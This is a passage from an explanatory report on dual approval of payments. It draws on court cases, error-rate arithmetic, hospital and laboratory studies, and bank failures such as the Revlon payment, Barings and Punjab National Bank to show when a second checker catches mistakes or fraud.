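The law firm Day Pitney's note *Court Rules Bank's Security Procedures Were Not Commercially Reasonable* (2012) points out that the bank's chosen technology fully complied with the supervisors' guidance, but the First Circuit still found the security procedure commercially unreasonable. The court stressed that the bank's failures together, rather than any single one, had decided the case. The bank had increased the risk by asking its security questions so often, then ignored clear warnings of fraud when it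 could have reviewed the payments or called the customer.

The First Circuit overturned the lower court's judgment for the bank but also declined to give judgment for Patco, so Patco did not automatically get its money back. The lower court still had to consider what responsibilities Patco had, and the two sides disagreed about whether Patco had known of the bank's email alerts and how the thieves had obtained the login. The judges suggested that the parties might be wiser to settle.

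Unlike Choice, Patco had not refused a safer procedure, so its bank could not rely on the special rule about declined protection. Patco's payments were also regular enough for a theft to stand out. The two courts may disagree less than the results suggest. The Eighth Circuit would not make a bank read every payment, while the First Circuit objected to a bank ignoring payments that its own software had marked as suspicious. A bank employee could have given those few payments a second check without approving all the others.

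### How far second approval is compulsory

None of these rules requires every bank or company to have a second person approve every payment. BaFin's rule comes closest, because it requires two votes and specifies which departments must cast them, but it covers only lending and has wide exemptions. Elsewhere, the firmer requirement is to have adequate controls and separate people's responsibilities, and a second approver is a familiar way to do this. A bank that lets one employee send large wires alone would have to persuade its examiners that some other control is good enough, so dual control may be hard to avoid in practice even where no law mentions it.

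Some laws that require a check before a transaction, such as US market-access rules for brokers, require automatic limits rather than a human approver. The EU AI Act has separate provisions on human oversight of some AI systems.

American companies face mainly financial pressure to use dual control, because a company that waives it may lose its claim against the bank after a theft. The bank benefits from offering dual control whether or not the company accepts, so it has good reason to keep a signed refusal on file. It has much less reason to check whether approvers at companies that accept are reading the payments.

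Article 4A also gives a company little protection against its own approvers' mistakes. If a fraudster posing as a supplier deceives both the clerk and the manager, the payment they approve is still authorised. The bank can normally treat it as genuine, and the company must try to recover the money from the fraudster.

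## How much does a second check catch?

A second check often catches fewer errors than multiplying the two checkers' miss rates would suggest. If each checker independently missed one error in ten, the two together would miss only one in a hundred. But people tend to miss the same errors, and they may take less care when they know someone else is checking too. Trials of payment approval are scarce, so most of the evidence comes from data entry, hospitals and laboratory games about bribery.

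### The arithmetic

If the maker's error rate is e and the checker misses a share m of those errors, the share of payments still wrong after one check is e × m.

If clerks at a hypothetical bank enter 100,000 payments and get 0.5% of them wrong, they make 500 errors. A checker who misses 10% of those errors leaves 50, and a second checker who misses 10% of those 50 leaves 5.

This works only if the checkers' misses are independent, meaning that the second checker is as likely to catch an error the first one missed as any other error. That assumption fails for common-cause errors, which several checkers miss for the same reason, such as a shared false belief or the same misleading screen. The laundry's altered account number is one, because every checker relies on the same supplier record. Three people approved a mistaken Citibank transfer in 2020 because they shared a false belief about the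 software. AI models that check one another can also miss the same kinds of error.

Let c be the share of errors that are common-cause, and suppose every checker misses them. The share of payments still wrong after one check is then:

e × [c + (1 − c) × m]

If c is 20%, 100 of the bank's 500 errors get past every checker. The first checker also misses 10% of the other 400, or 40 errors, so 140 remain. A second checker misses 4 of those 40, which leaves 104. More checkers can't bring the total below 100.

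The bank would do better to reduce the common-cause errors, for example by giving its one checker a separate source of information. If that cut c from 20% to 10%, a single checker would leave 95 errors, fewer than two checkers would leave at 20%.

Misses can also overlap because some errors are harder to see. Suppose half the errors are easy and checkers miss 2% of them, while the other half are hard and checkers miss 18%. The average is still 10%, so one checker still leaves 50 errors. But two checkers leave about 8, not 5, because most of the errors the first checker missed are also hard for the second.

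### Less effort when others also check

The formulas treat e and m as fixed, but both can rise when people rely on one another. A maker may skip a last look at the payment because a checker will see it, and a checker may skim because the maker is reliable or because another checker comes next. The table shows how many errors remain among the invented bank's 100,000 payments.

| Arrangement | Errors left if misses are independent | Errors left if 20% are common-cause |
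|---|---|---|
| No checker | 500 | 500 |
| One checker who misses 10% | 50 | 140 |
| Two checkers who each miss 10% | 5 | 104 |
| One checker who misses 30% | 150 | 220 |
| Two checkers who each miss 30% | 45 | 136 |
| Maker errs twice as often, one checker misses 30% | 300 | 440 |

If misses are independent, two checkers who each miss 30% of errors together miss 9%, barely better than one careful checker who misses 10%. The break-even point is the square root of the careful checker's miss rate m, here about 32%. If each of the two misses more than that, the bank would be better off with the one careful checker. A check achieves nothing if it makes the maker err twice as often and the checker misses half the errors. The bank then sends out 500 wrong payments, as it did without a checker.

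Checkers also find it hard to notice their own carelessness. If 0.5% of payments contain errors, a checker who approves every payment without reading it makes the right decision 99.5% of the time.

Checkers may also have social reasons to be lenient. Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran two experiments with 724 people, who repeatedly rolled a die in private and reported the result to a "leader", a computer program they thought was a person. Participants earned more for reporting higher numbers, and the leader could accept a report or check it.

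People cheated more when the leader checked less. They also rated leaders who checked less as more moral, trustworthy and competent, and entrusted them with more money in another game. In the second experiment, people favored these leaders specifically when the leaders also gained from the cheating. A bank's checker normally gains nothing from a clerk's mistakes, so the finding applies best to colleagues who share a bonus or a sales target.

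### Re-keying compared with checking by eye

A second check can mean retyping the data, as the operator of a punched-card verifier had to, or just looking at it, as a manager can at an approval screen. *Preventing human error* (Barchard and Pace, 2011) compared the two methods. It randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to enter data once, enter it once and check it by eye, or enter it twice. After some training, each student entered 30 sheets containing six types of data.

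Checking by eye left about 30 times as many errors as double entry and was not significantly better than entering the data once without checking. If checking by eye did almost nothing, double entry removed about 97% of the errors. Because of the errors that remained, two-thirds of the students who checked by eye got a wrong value for coefficient alpha, a standard measure of how well the items in a questionnaire agree with one another. Some of these values were off by more than 0.40, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1.

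A follow-up experiment, *Double entry and read aloud identify more errors than visual checking* (Hensley, Grob and Barchard, 2011), randomly assigned people to check data by eye, by double entry or by reading it aloud. Checking by eye left 14 times as many errors as the other two methods. A plausible reason is that both of those take the checker through every item, while a person who only looks can skip a line without noticing.

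The factor of 30 probably does not apply to payments. The students were handling long sheets of data and seem to have checked their own entries. The hotel's manager checks someone else's work, reads only a few details per payment, and may know roughly what the laundry charges.

Even so, the experiments give good reason to doubt that someone who glances at a screen misses only 10% of typing errors. They also strengthen the case for making the manager re-key the amount of a large payment.

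### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals have studied second checks for longer. For some high-risk medicines, two nurses must confirm the patient and the dose before one of them gives it.

*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison of single and double checks. Nurses made 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines with a single check and 2.12 with a double check, which is 29% lower, or one error fewer for roughly every 1,160 medicines. The researchers who made the comparison doubted that such a small effect mattered clinically.

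After the second check, 71% of the errors survived, and the formula can produce that number in two very different ways. The second nurse may have missed 71% of errors, with no common-cause errors at all. Or the second nurse may have missed only 10% of ordinary errors, while 68% of all errors were common-cause. If the hospital added a third nurse, the surviving share would fall from 71% to about 50% in the first case, but only to 68% in the second.

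*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports a similar benefit, a 30% lower risk of omitted doses with double-checking. But only 11 of the 260 double-checked prescriptions had omitted doses, so a few more or fewer cases would change the figure considerably.

The same paper cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to conclude that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Most of the studies it reviewed did not define an independent double check or did not measure whether nurses carried one out. When such a study finds no benefit, it is unclear whether independent checks failed to reduce errors or were not carried out.

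Nurses' double-checks are often not independent. A 2026 review, *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, distinguishes independent checks from "primed" ones, in which the second nurse confirms an answer the first has already supplied. The paperwork may look the same for both. The hotel's manager also does a primed check, because the clerk's figure is already on the screen. The review lists obstacles that accounts staff would also recognise, including interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second person and the belief that the check is unnecessary. The paper on oncology nurses adds that double-checking spreads responsibility between two people, so each may feel less of it.

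In a 2025 simulation, *Opioid Room of Horrors*, researchers planted errors in a mock treatment room and recorded how hospital staff prepared and gave an opioid. A full double check had seven steps, and the median participant performed one. Just under half checked the dose, and fewer than 30% performed each of the other steps.

Participants did better at spotting hazards, finding a median of six out of eight. But only 55% noticed that the drug had the wrong strength or form, and only 60% noticed that the patient's wristband and record had different names. On those two errors, m would be 45% and 40%. Staff may take more or less care with a real patient.

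Payment approvers have some advantages over nurses, since they usually work away from the maker and can often leave a payment in the list until they have time to read it. But a nurse has the medicine in hand, while the hotel's manager may not have the invoice. A bank therefore can't take its value of m from the hospital figures, but they do show how far the check people perform can differ from the written procedure.

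### What a bank's rejection rate can show

Approval software can count how many payments checkers reject, but the rejection rate depends on the makers as much as on the checkers, so it is an unreliable measure of the checkers' value.

Suppose all errors are ordinary ones. If the invented bank's clerks make 500 errors and the checker misses 10%, the checker rejects 450 payments. At another bank of the same size, the clerks make 900 errors and the checker misses half, so that checker also rejects 450. Both banks have a rejection rate of 0.45%, but the first sends out 50 wrong payments and the second sends out 450.

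A very low rejection rate is just as ambiguous. The makers may be very accurate, perhaps because they know that someone will read their work, or the checkers may be approving everything unread. Checkers may also reject a correct payment by mistake, or because the company has decided to postpone it.

To estimate m, a bank also has to know how many errors got through. Reconciliation and customer complaints reveal some of them, but are less useful for common-cause errors, since staff who reconcile against the same faulty supplier record may miss the same problem. Like the hospital researchers, the bank could instead plant known errors, count how many the checkers catch, and stop the rest before the money leaves.

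### Bribery games with two officials

Multiplying probabilities also seems to show that a second person deters fraud. If one official in four would take a bribe and both officials must agree, a briber should succeed only about once in sixteen attempts. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested this idea with 192 participants in Munich.

In each of ten rounds, a briber could offer an official up to 12 units of experimental money, which the experimenter tripled. An official who accepted could then do the briber a favour worth 16 units, at a cost of 4. The favour also took 24 units from outsiders, either other participants or the charity Doctors without Borders.

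When one official decided alone, 25% of possible deals succeeded. In other versions of the game, two officials had to agree. They first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. If they never agreed, the honest choice applied, so either official could block the deal.

Having a second official made corruption more common. If the two officials had chosen independently, the success rate would have been about 6%. It was 47% when both received a full bribe and 42% when they split one.

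The veto did little because officials who objected often gave way. They did so in 86 of the 144 deals where the officials at first disagreed about doing the favour. Schikora also classified 132 statements from the messages. More than half were arguments for tactics that would bring in more bribes over time, and only 12% mentioned the harm to outsiders.

But persuasion cannot explain the whole gap between 6% and the actual results. If every official who objected at first had stuck to that choice, 24% of deals would have succeeded in one version and 22% in the other, about the same as with a single official. The two officials often agreed from the start. One likely reason is that they were considering the same bribe, and large bribes tempted both of them.

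Horten's student seminar paper at the University of Passau, *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* (2018), tested the role of conversation more directly in an experiment with 177 participants. A firm could offer two officials a bribe, and it got what it wanted only if both accepted. Some pairs could chat for 30 seconds first, and the others could not talk.

Without a chat, individual officials accepted about half the bribes, and both officials in a pair accepted the same bribe 25% of the time, as expected if they decided independently. With a chat, individual officials accepted only slightly more often, at 52%, but both accepted 41% of the time because they coordinated their answers. Pairs made the same choice 79% of the time when they could chat, compared with 50% when they could not.

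The stakes were very low. Participants received snacks instead of money, and the harm to society was a sheet of paper that the experimenter tore up for each successful bribe. Horten also changed the groups every round, whereas Schikora's participants kept the same partners throughout.

Horten describes two other experiments that support the same conclusion. In one, groups of three people in China and Germany discussed whether to offer or accept bribes, and requiring them to agree did not reduce corruption. In the other, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch applied the four-eyes principle to pairs of bribers who could not communicate. These pairs paid fewer bribes than single bribers over repeated rounds, but the principle had no effect when people played only once.

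So the four-eyes principle worked better when the two people could not talk, but the experiments also differed in other ways, including which side had to agree. All of them gave the second person a share of the profit, whereas a bank's checker usually has a salary to lose and no stake in the clerk's scheme. The results are therefore a reason to worry about two colleagues who could both gain from a fraud, but they don't measure how well an honest checker restrains a dishonest clerk.

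### Dishonest pairs and die rolls

In *The collaborative roots of corruption*, Weisel and Shalvi (2015) studied joint dishonesty with an even simpler task. One person rolled a die in private and reported the number. A partner saw the report, rolled another die and reported the result. Both earned money if the reported numbers matched, and higher matches paid more. Honest pairs would match about one time in six, but participants reported far more matches than that. They also lied more than people who did a similar task alone.

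Later evidence supports the general finding but not every detail. In *The collaborative roots of corruption*, Wouda, Bijlstra and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment and stressed the importance of context. The entry of the same name in FORRT's online atlas of replications records their result as "mixed", a judgement taken from the abstract. In *Collaborative Dishonesty*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues pooled 87,771 decisions by 10,923 people across 21 tasks, so research on joint cheating no longer depends on one experiment.

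In Weisel and Shalvi's game the partners had no reason to cheat each other, but real accomplices often do. *Trust and trustworthiness in the villain's dilemma* (Andrighetto, Angelovski and colleagues, 2025) added the risk of being cheated by a partner, in a game with 378 students in Rome. The second player could match the first player's number, so that both earned money, or report a number one lower and take everything. Players could also stay out for a small fixed payment.

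The results depended on what the players knew about one another. When everyone in a group of six could see what each player had reported in the previous round, both players reported a six, the most profitable joint lie, in 39% of pairs. When players learned only their current partner's last report, the figure was between 9% and 12%. Many first players lost their money to a partner who undercut them.

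This gives banks a reason to rotate checkers or assign them at random, so that a dishonest clerk has less chance to learn which manager would cooperate. The comparison is imperfect because, by chance, more of the students in the open groups had taken part in earlier experiments, and students in those groups had also reported higher numbers when playing alone. Andrighetto and colleagues found the same pattern after adjusting for these differences.

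### Fraud losses with and without controls

Laboratory games involve small sums, so companies often turn to surveys of real frauds. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases of people cheating the organisations they worked for. ACFE members investigated these cases between January 2024 and September 2025, and the median loss was $104,000.

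ACFE compared organisations with and without each of 18 controls. Dual approval is not one of the 18. The closest is probably management review, which is broader and can include looking over accounts long after a payment has gone out. The table shows five of the controls.

| Control | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | $84,000 | $186,000 | 55% |
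| Proactive data monitoring | $70,000 | $150,000 | 53% |
| Code of conduct | $100,000 | $200,000 | 50% |
| Job rotation or mandatory holiday | $65,000 | $128,000 | 49% |
| Employee support programmes | $80,000 | $125,000 | 36% |

Frauds also lasted a median of 10 months in organisations with management review and 18 months in those without it. The survey cannot show that the controls caused the lower losses. ACFE usually describes them as "associated with" lower losses, but in one place it says that having a control "reduced" losses by more than a third on average.

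The main problem is that the sample includes only frauds that happened and were discovered, not those that a checker blocked or a clerk never attempted. This can distort the comparison in either direction. For example, if management review prevented every small fraud but no large ones, the median loss among the remaining cases would rise, and a useful control would look harmful. Each investigator also reported only their largest case, so the sample leaves out many smaller ones.

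Organisations with controls also differ from those without them in other ways, such as size. Among organisations with at least 100 employees, 79% had management review, compared with 41% of smaller ones. A company that reviews its accounts probably also has auditors, a hotline and staff training, and the survey's simple comparisons cannot separate their effects. For example, the loss from a fraud was half as large at organisations with a written code of conduct, but the code is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since well-run companies are probably more likely to have one.

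In the survey's banking and financial services cases, management review uncovered 16% of the frauds and tips uncovered 40%. But a second approver's main job is to stop a payment before it leaves, and the survey doesn't count payments stopped this way because it covers completed frauds.

ACFE also found that collusion went with larger losses. The median loss was $55,000 for one perpetrator, $125,000 for two and $324,000 for three or more. About half of all cases involved more than one person. ACFE suggests that groups may steal more because they can get past controls that would stop one person, but large thefts may also need more people.

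## Why have several approvers passed the same mistake?

Several honest approvers can pass the same mistake if they share a false belief about the software, or if the screen they all rely on does not show where the money will go. The American bank Citigroup made two such errors. In August 2020 three people approved a payment to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon that was about $894 million too large. In April 2024 two people passed a credit of $81 trillion, instead of $280, to a customer's account. The Revlon error led to a trial that made the staff's emails public. Most of what the public knows about the $81 trillion credit comes from one newspaper report.

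### A repayment that nobody intended

In 2016 Revlon borrowed $1.8 billion from a large group of lenders, with repayment due in 2023. As the lenders' agent, Citibank, Citigroup's main banking unit, collected Revlon's payments and passed them on. *In re Citibank* (2022), a decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, describes in detail what went wrong on 11 August 2020 and repeats the findings of the trial judge, Jesse Furman, almost word for word.

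Five of the lenders were exchanging their shares of the loan for shares of a new one. Revlon owed those five interest up to that day, and for administrative convenience it decided to pay all the other lenders their interest too. The interest totaled about $7.8 million. Revlon was not repaying any of the principal, the money it had borrowed.

Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, had no simple way to do this. The easiest method, and perhaps the only one, was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were paying off the whole loan. Flexcube would then pay all the lenders their interest, but it would also create a repayment of the outstanding principal, about $894 million. Staff had to divert that repayment to a "wash account", which kept the money inside the bank. They could then set the loan up again without the five departing lenders.

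The correct procedure was therefore to record a huge repayment and then stop the money from going out. A checker who saw $894 million on the screen had no reason for alarm, because a correct entry would have shown the same figure.

Most Flexcube payments went to outsiders, so the software sent every payment out by wire by default. To override this, staff had to enter the wash account in "ALL" of three fields, FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL, according to Citibank's manual. The maker filled in only PRINCIPAL.

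### Three approvals and a warning

Citibank used a six-eye procedure for the transaction. The maker and the checker worked for Wipro, a contractor based in India, and the final approver was a senior Citibank manager in Delaware. All three believed that filling in the PRINCIPAL field was enough to keep the principal in the bank.

The screen made that belief easy to hold. *Citibank's $900 Million Black Swan*, a commentary on the case by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, describes a screenshot in which the user clearly directs "PRINCIPAL" to an internal account. Anyone checking where the principal was going would naturally look at that field and find the right account there.

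The maker built the transaction between 5:15 and 5:45 pm, then emailed the checker that the principal was going to the wash account. The checker reviewed the entry and passed the same message to the approver, who replied, "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash." The emails described what the team meant to do, but nobody had confirmed that Flexcube would do it, so the summary the approver read already contained the mistake.

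When the checker released the payment, staff's so-called "stop sign" appeared, a warning that funds would be "sent out of the bank" with a prompt to continue. It did not show the amount or distinguish interest from principal. The checker clicked "YES" because the interest was supposed to leave. The same warning would presumably have appeared if the maker had filled in all three fields, so it could not help anyone tell a correct payment from a mistaken one.

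After the money had gone, the maker and checker had one more chance to notice the mistake. At 6:53 pm the maker sent the checker screenshots for the file, which listed both $7.8 million and $894 million under "Amount Paid". The maker assumed that the larger sum had gone to the wash account.

This was a common-cause error, so a fourth approver with the same belief would have missed it as well.

### The discovery the next morning

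At about 9 am the checker began a routine reconciliation, looking for "cash breaks", or differences between the previous day's credits and debits. The checker soon found very large ones, and at 9:37 told the approver that the principal seemed to have gone out.

This was weak segregation of duties, since the checker was reconciling payments he had helped approve. The reconciliation still caught an honest mistake because it used a record of the money that had actually moved, and that record did not depend on anyone's understanding of the three fields.

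Even after the team knew that almost $900 million had gone to the wrong place, they looked at the screen again and still thought it was correct. The approver suspected a "tech issue", warned colleagues that Flexcube was "not working properly", and sent the technology team screenshots to show that the staff had ticked the right boxes. He learned only later that day that the entry itself was wrong. The team would probably not have caught the mistake by looking more carefully at the same screen the evening before.

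Citibank began sending recall notices at about 2:25 pm, nearly five hours after the checker's email.

### Who kept the money

The missing principal was Citibank's own money, because Revlon had sent the bank only enough for the interest. Managers representing about 200 lenders returned about $385 million. Ten other managers, representing 126 lenders, refused to return about $500 million. They had a strong financial reason to refuse, because Citibank had paid these lenders in full when Revlon seemed to be insolvent and investors were selling shares of the loan for 20 to 30 cents on the dollar.

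New York law normally lets a payer recover a mistaken payment, even if the payer was careless. The lenders relied on an exception called "discharge for value", which lets a creditor keep money that pays off a debt if the creditor did not mislead the payer and had no notice of the mistake.

In February 2021 Furman ruled that the exception protected the lenders. Each had received exactly what Revlon owed, and he thought it reasonable for them to assume that one of the world's most sophisticated banks had meant to pay. According to a memo on the ruling by the law firm Cadwalader, he thought an amount even slightly off would have given the lenders reason to suspect a typing error. The payment looked right to the lenders for much the same reason it had looked right to Citibank's staff. Flexcube had correctly calculated a full repayment, but nobody had intended to make one.

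The Second Circuit overturned the ruling in September 2022, for two reasons. One was that the exception covered only money that a creditor was entitled to at the time, and Revlon's loan was not due for another three years. The other was that the lenders had enough warning signs to make a careful investor ask questions:

- Citibank had not sent the advance notice of early repayment that the loan agreement required.
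- Revlon did not appear to have nearly $1 billion to spend.
- Revlon could have bought back at least part of the loan far more cheaply on the market.
- Only four days earlier, Revlon had made an offer to other creditors so that it would not have to repay this loan early.

A phone call to Citibank would have cleared the matter up, but none of the ten managers made one. The judges recognised that the lenders had no incentive to call, since learning of the mistake would not have benefited them. They therefore asked what a prudent investor facing an avoidable loss would have done.

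By December 2022 all ten managers had agreed to return the money, and Furman dismissed the case. Bloomberg News' *Citigroup's $900 Million Revlon Blunder Ends With a Dismissal After Bank's Victory* reports that $504 million was still in dispute. Banking Dive reports that under the settlement, Citi would pass certain interest and loan repayments to the lenders who had returned the mistaken money.

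Citibank lost in 2021 and won in 2022, but both rulings decided who could keep the money, not whether its approval procedure was adequate. In the Choice Escrow and Patco cases, by contrast, thieves had sent the money, so the judges had to assess the banks' security procedures.

In October 2020, US regulators separately fined Citi $400 million and ordered it to improve its risk management, data and internal controls. Banking Dive describes the fine as "presumably in part" a response to the Revlon payment.

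### The $81 trillion credit

The Irish Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025) republishes the Financial Times's report on the later error. The Financial Times had seen an internal account of the error and spoken to two people familiar with it.

In mid-March 2024, a check for possible sanctions violations blocked four transactions, totaling $280, to a customer's escrow account in Brazil. The bank soon cleared them, but they remained stuck in its system. The technology team told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a backup screen that staff rarely used. The amount field on that screen was pre-filled with 15 zeros, which the employee had to delete but did not.

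A second employee, whose job was to check the transaction, also missed the error and approved it for processing the next morning. Ninety minutes after the credit posted, a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances. Citi reversed the credit several hours later, and no money left the bank.

The second employee's mistake is harder to explain than the approvals in the Revlon case, because no one needed to know how the software worked to see that $81 trillion was wrong. The amount was more than 500 times Citigroup's own stock market value, which Lake (2025) puts at about $150 billion in *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning*. The second employee may have checked the customer's details without reading the amount, or may have misread a long row of digits, but the published account does not give the reason. Anna Kooi of the accounting firm Wipfli, commenting from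 outside the bank, told Lake that the lapse might point to gaps in training, alert thresholds that did not work, or complacency.

In CBS News' *Citi mistakenly credits $81 trillion to customer account*, a Citigroup spokesperson says that a payment of this size "could not actually have been executed" and that other controls would have stopped any money from leaving. This is believable, since the entry was between two of Citi's own ledger accounts and no bank has $81 trillion to send. The statement is less reassuring about smaller errors, because if the employee had left only five extra zeros, the $280 would have become $28 million, which a large bank could easily pay.

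*Citi's wealth unit reports $6B near miss* (Gillespie, 2025) describes a similar error at another Citi business in the same month. An employee in wealth management pasted a customer's account number into the field for the dollar amount. The bank almost moved about $6 billion and found the error on the next business day. It is unclear how many people had approved the transfer, so the case is better evidence about careless input than about checkers.

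The Financial Times also saw an internal report that counted ten near misses of $1 billion or more at Citi in 2024, down from 13 in 2023. In a near miss, a bank processes the wrong amount but can get the money back. Former regulators and bank risk managers told the newspaper that near misses this large were unusual among US banks.

None of these figures measures how often second approval fails. The count does not show how many of the ten errors had passed an approver and, like ACFE's fraud survey, it leaves out cases that an approver stopped. Banks do not have to report near misses to regulators and have little reason to publicise routine cases of a checker declining a bad payment.

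### What the two errors had in common

In both cases, the software did the wrong thing by default. Flexcube sent the principal out unless staff filled in three fields, and the backup screen kept its zeros unless someone deleted them. Mistakes like these are hard for checkers to catch because they are used to looking for wrong entries and may not notice a step the maker has left out.

Both transactions were also workarounds. One team had to process the transaction as if Revlon were paying off its loan, and the other had to use an unfamiliar screen because the normal route was blocked. Approvers can recognise an odd transaction of a type they handle every day, but they have little to compare a workaround with.

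The shared false belief is well documented only in the Revlon case. The approvers in that case also relied on the same screen and one another's summaries, none of which showed how much money would leave the bank. It is uncertain what the second employee saw in 2024. In both cases, the person who found the error was looking at the bank's balances or completed transactions instead of rereading the instruction.

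### Would the proposed remedies have worked?

The table gives a rough judgement of whether each remedy would have prevented the two errors. Nobody has tested these alternatives.

| Remedy | Revlon payment | $81 trillion credit |
|---|---|---|
| One more approver at the same screen | Probably not, if they shared the belief | Perhaps, if they read the amount |
| Checking each field against written instructions | Yes, because the manual was correct | Only if the instructions mentioned the zeros |
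| A safer default | Yes | Yes, if the amount field started empty |
| A fixed upper limit on payments | Probably not, because large banks make genuine payments of this size | Yes |
| A warning that shows how much will leave the bank | Probably | Probably not, because the entry was internal |
| Comparing the payment with the money or instruction received | Yes | Yes |

A safer default in Flexcube, keeping all money inside the bank until someone chose to send it, would have added a step to almost every payment, and staff might soon have clicked through it out of habit. Some payments would have gone out late because somebody forgot the step, although a late payment is usually easier to fix than a mistaken one. A narrower change might have been enough. Citibank could have replaced the three fields with one, or made Flexcube reject any entry with the wash account in PRINCIPAL but not in FRONT and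 FUND, provided staff never had a good reason to make one.

To correct the false belief, the warning would have had to show that about $902 million was going to outside accounts and nothing was going to the wash account. A dollar figure alone would not have been enough. The maker saw $894 million listed as paid and assumed it had gone to the wash account, and the checker could have explained away the figure in the same way.

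Re-keying would have helped only if the second person had typed the right information. If the Revlon checker had filled in the Flexcube fields again from scratch, he would probably have left the same two empty, and the entries would have matched. If he had been required to enter how much money should leave the bank, he would have typed $7.8 million, and the software could have stopped the payment. In the 2024 case, a second employee typing the amount from the original instruction would probably have exposed the extra zeros, unless the checker's screen was also prefilled with 15 zeros.

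Comparing the payment with an outside record looks like the most dependable of these remedies. Revlon had sent Citibank only enough for the interest, and the bank then paid out more than a hundred times as much. A person or a program could have noticed the difference without knowing anything about the wash account. Banks sometimes pay out their own money on purpose, so someone would still have had to look into the mismatches.

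FStech's *Citi narrowly avoids $6bn copy-paste error* reports that the bank responded by introducing a companywide tool to help vet large, anomalous payments. Such a tool should catch an account number entered in the amount field. The Revlon payment would be harder to catch because it exactly matched a real debt. The tool would have to take into account that the debt was not due until 2023, or that Revlon had not supplied the money.

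Cadwalader also suggests adding "claw-back" clauses to loan agreements, which would oblige lenders to return mistaken payments. Such a clause would not have stopped Citibank's payment, but it might have spared the bank two years of litigation. A faster recall would have been less useful. Cadwalader explains that, under Furman's 2021 ruling, a lender could keep the money unless it had notice of the mistake before the money arrived, so even a recall notice sent within minutes would have been too late.

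## Which frauds did dual control stop, and which got past it?

Nobody was trying to mislead Citigroup's approvers, who made honest mistakes, but a fraudster looks for the weakest part of the procedure. Dual control can stop a fraud only if two people actually take part, at least one of them is honest, the system correctly identifies who is approving, and the approver sees the true transaction. Barings, Punjab National Bank, Bangladesh Bank, Arup and Bybit each lost large sums when one of these conditions failed. Cases in which dual control stopped a fraud are much harder to document.

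### Barings: one man traded and kept the books

Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old, collapsed on 26 February 1995 because of losses at a subsidiary in Singapore, where Nick Leeson was general manager and head trader. Barings allowed him to make low-risk trades that profited from small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka futures exchanges. Instead, he secretly bet on the direction of Japanese shares and bonds, and hid the losses in an account numbered 88888.

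Leeson could hide his losses because he also ran the back office, which processed the paperwork for his trades. Normally a settlement clerk compares a trader's records with the exchange's and reports any differences to someone other than the trader, but in Singapore the clerks worked for Leeson.

When Kenneth Clarke, Britain's finance minister, presented the official inquiry's findings to Parliament in July 1995, he said the concealment had begun almost as soon as Leeson took the job in 1992 (Hansard, 1995). The hidden loss passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million a year later, then reached £827 million after the collapse. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) puts the total loss at £927 million, including the cost of closing Leeson's positions.

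Managers in London could have acted as second approvers, because Leeson needed money from them to cover his losses. According to Clarke, they sent it without independently checking his requests or trying to match them to known trades. They seem to have thought they were lending to clients, but the bank's credit committee never formally reviewed the loans, even though they appeared to total more than £300 million against collateral of only about £31 million.

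Barings' internal auditors recommended in 1994 that Leeson give up the back office, but the bank did not act. His apparent success probably protected him from more questions. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia, managers at one point believed that his low-risk trading produced over 60% of the revenue from the group's worldwide derivatives business.

Once other people looked at the accounts, they soon discovered the fraud. *Collapse of Barings*, from Singapore's National Library Board, describes how a colleague asked Leeson to explain a discrepancy. Leeson said he had to visit his wife in hospital, left the office and fled to Kuala Lumpur on the night of 23 February. Staff found account 88888 the next day.

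Barings was not unusual in giving one person both jobs. The Basel Committee's *Framework for the Evaluation of Internal Control Systems* (1998), a consultation draft, reports that banks with large losses from poor controls had overlooked segregation of duties more often than any other principle. Senior managers at these banks had often given conflicting jobs to someone they thought highly of.

### Separate staff who stopped checking

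A bank can separate the jobs and still lose the protection if the second person stops checking. In January 2004 National Australia Bank, which then had five risk management committees, announced that its currency-option traders had hidden losses that it later put at A$360 million. The Association of Corporate Treasurers (2004) reports that the traders realised in October 2003 that the back office had stopped checking option trades between the bank's own desks. They could then enter one side of such a trade without the other, which gave them another way to hide losses.

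Approval limits can lapse in the same way. In a 2019 decision against Bank of Scotland, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that a director, Lynden Scourfield, had exceeded his authority in approving loans to financially distressed businesses for at least three years before anyone detected it. The FCA (2019) also found that the bank had identified suspicious conduct by May 2007 but did not give the regulator full details until July 2009. Scourfield's larger loans should have gone to someone more senior for approval. A limit written only in a policy document works only if the person it restricts obeys it, whereas software can refuse a loan that exceeds the limit.

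### Punjab National Bank: guarantees missing from the ledger

In February 2018 Punjab National Bank, which is mostly owned by the Indian state, disclosed about $1.8 billion of fraudulent transactions at one branch in Mumbai, an estimate it later raised to around $2 billion. The transactions were letters of undertaking, in which the bank promised to repay other banks if they lent to its customers. Overseas branches of several Indian banks relied on these promises to lend to companies linked to the jewellers Nirav Modi and Mehul Choksi. Both men deny wrongdoing.

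The bank's procedure required one employee to prepare a Swift message and another to verify it. In its first complaint to India's Central Bureau of Investigation, the bank accused two of its staff, a deputy manager and a junior clerk, of sending the guarantees without proper authority. If the accusation is right, two people did approve the messages, but they were working together. Even an honest clerk would have found it hard to refuse a manager from the same office. Indian newspapers also reported that staff shared passwords, in which case one person may have been able to send some messages alone.

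Even with two dishonest employees, the guarantees should have appeared in the bank's accounts. But the Swift terminal was not connected to the core banking software, which held the ledger, so staff had to enter each guarantee in both systems. The accused employees allegedly left out the ledger entry. The lending banks received genuine Swift messages, while Punjab National Bank's own books showed no debt. A manager who reviewed only the ledger, however carefully, would have found nothing wrong, so someone needed to compare it with the list of Swift messages sent.

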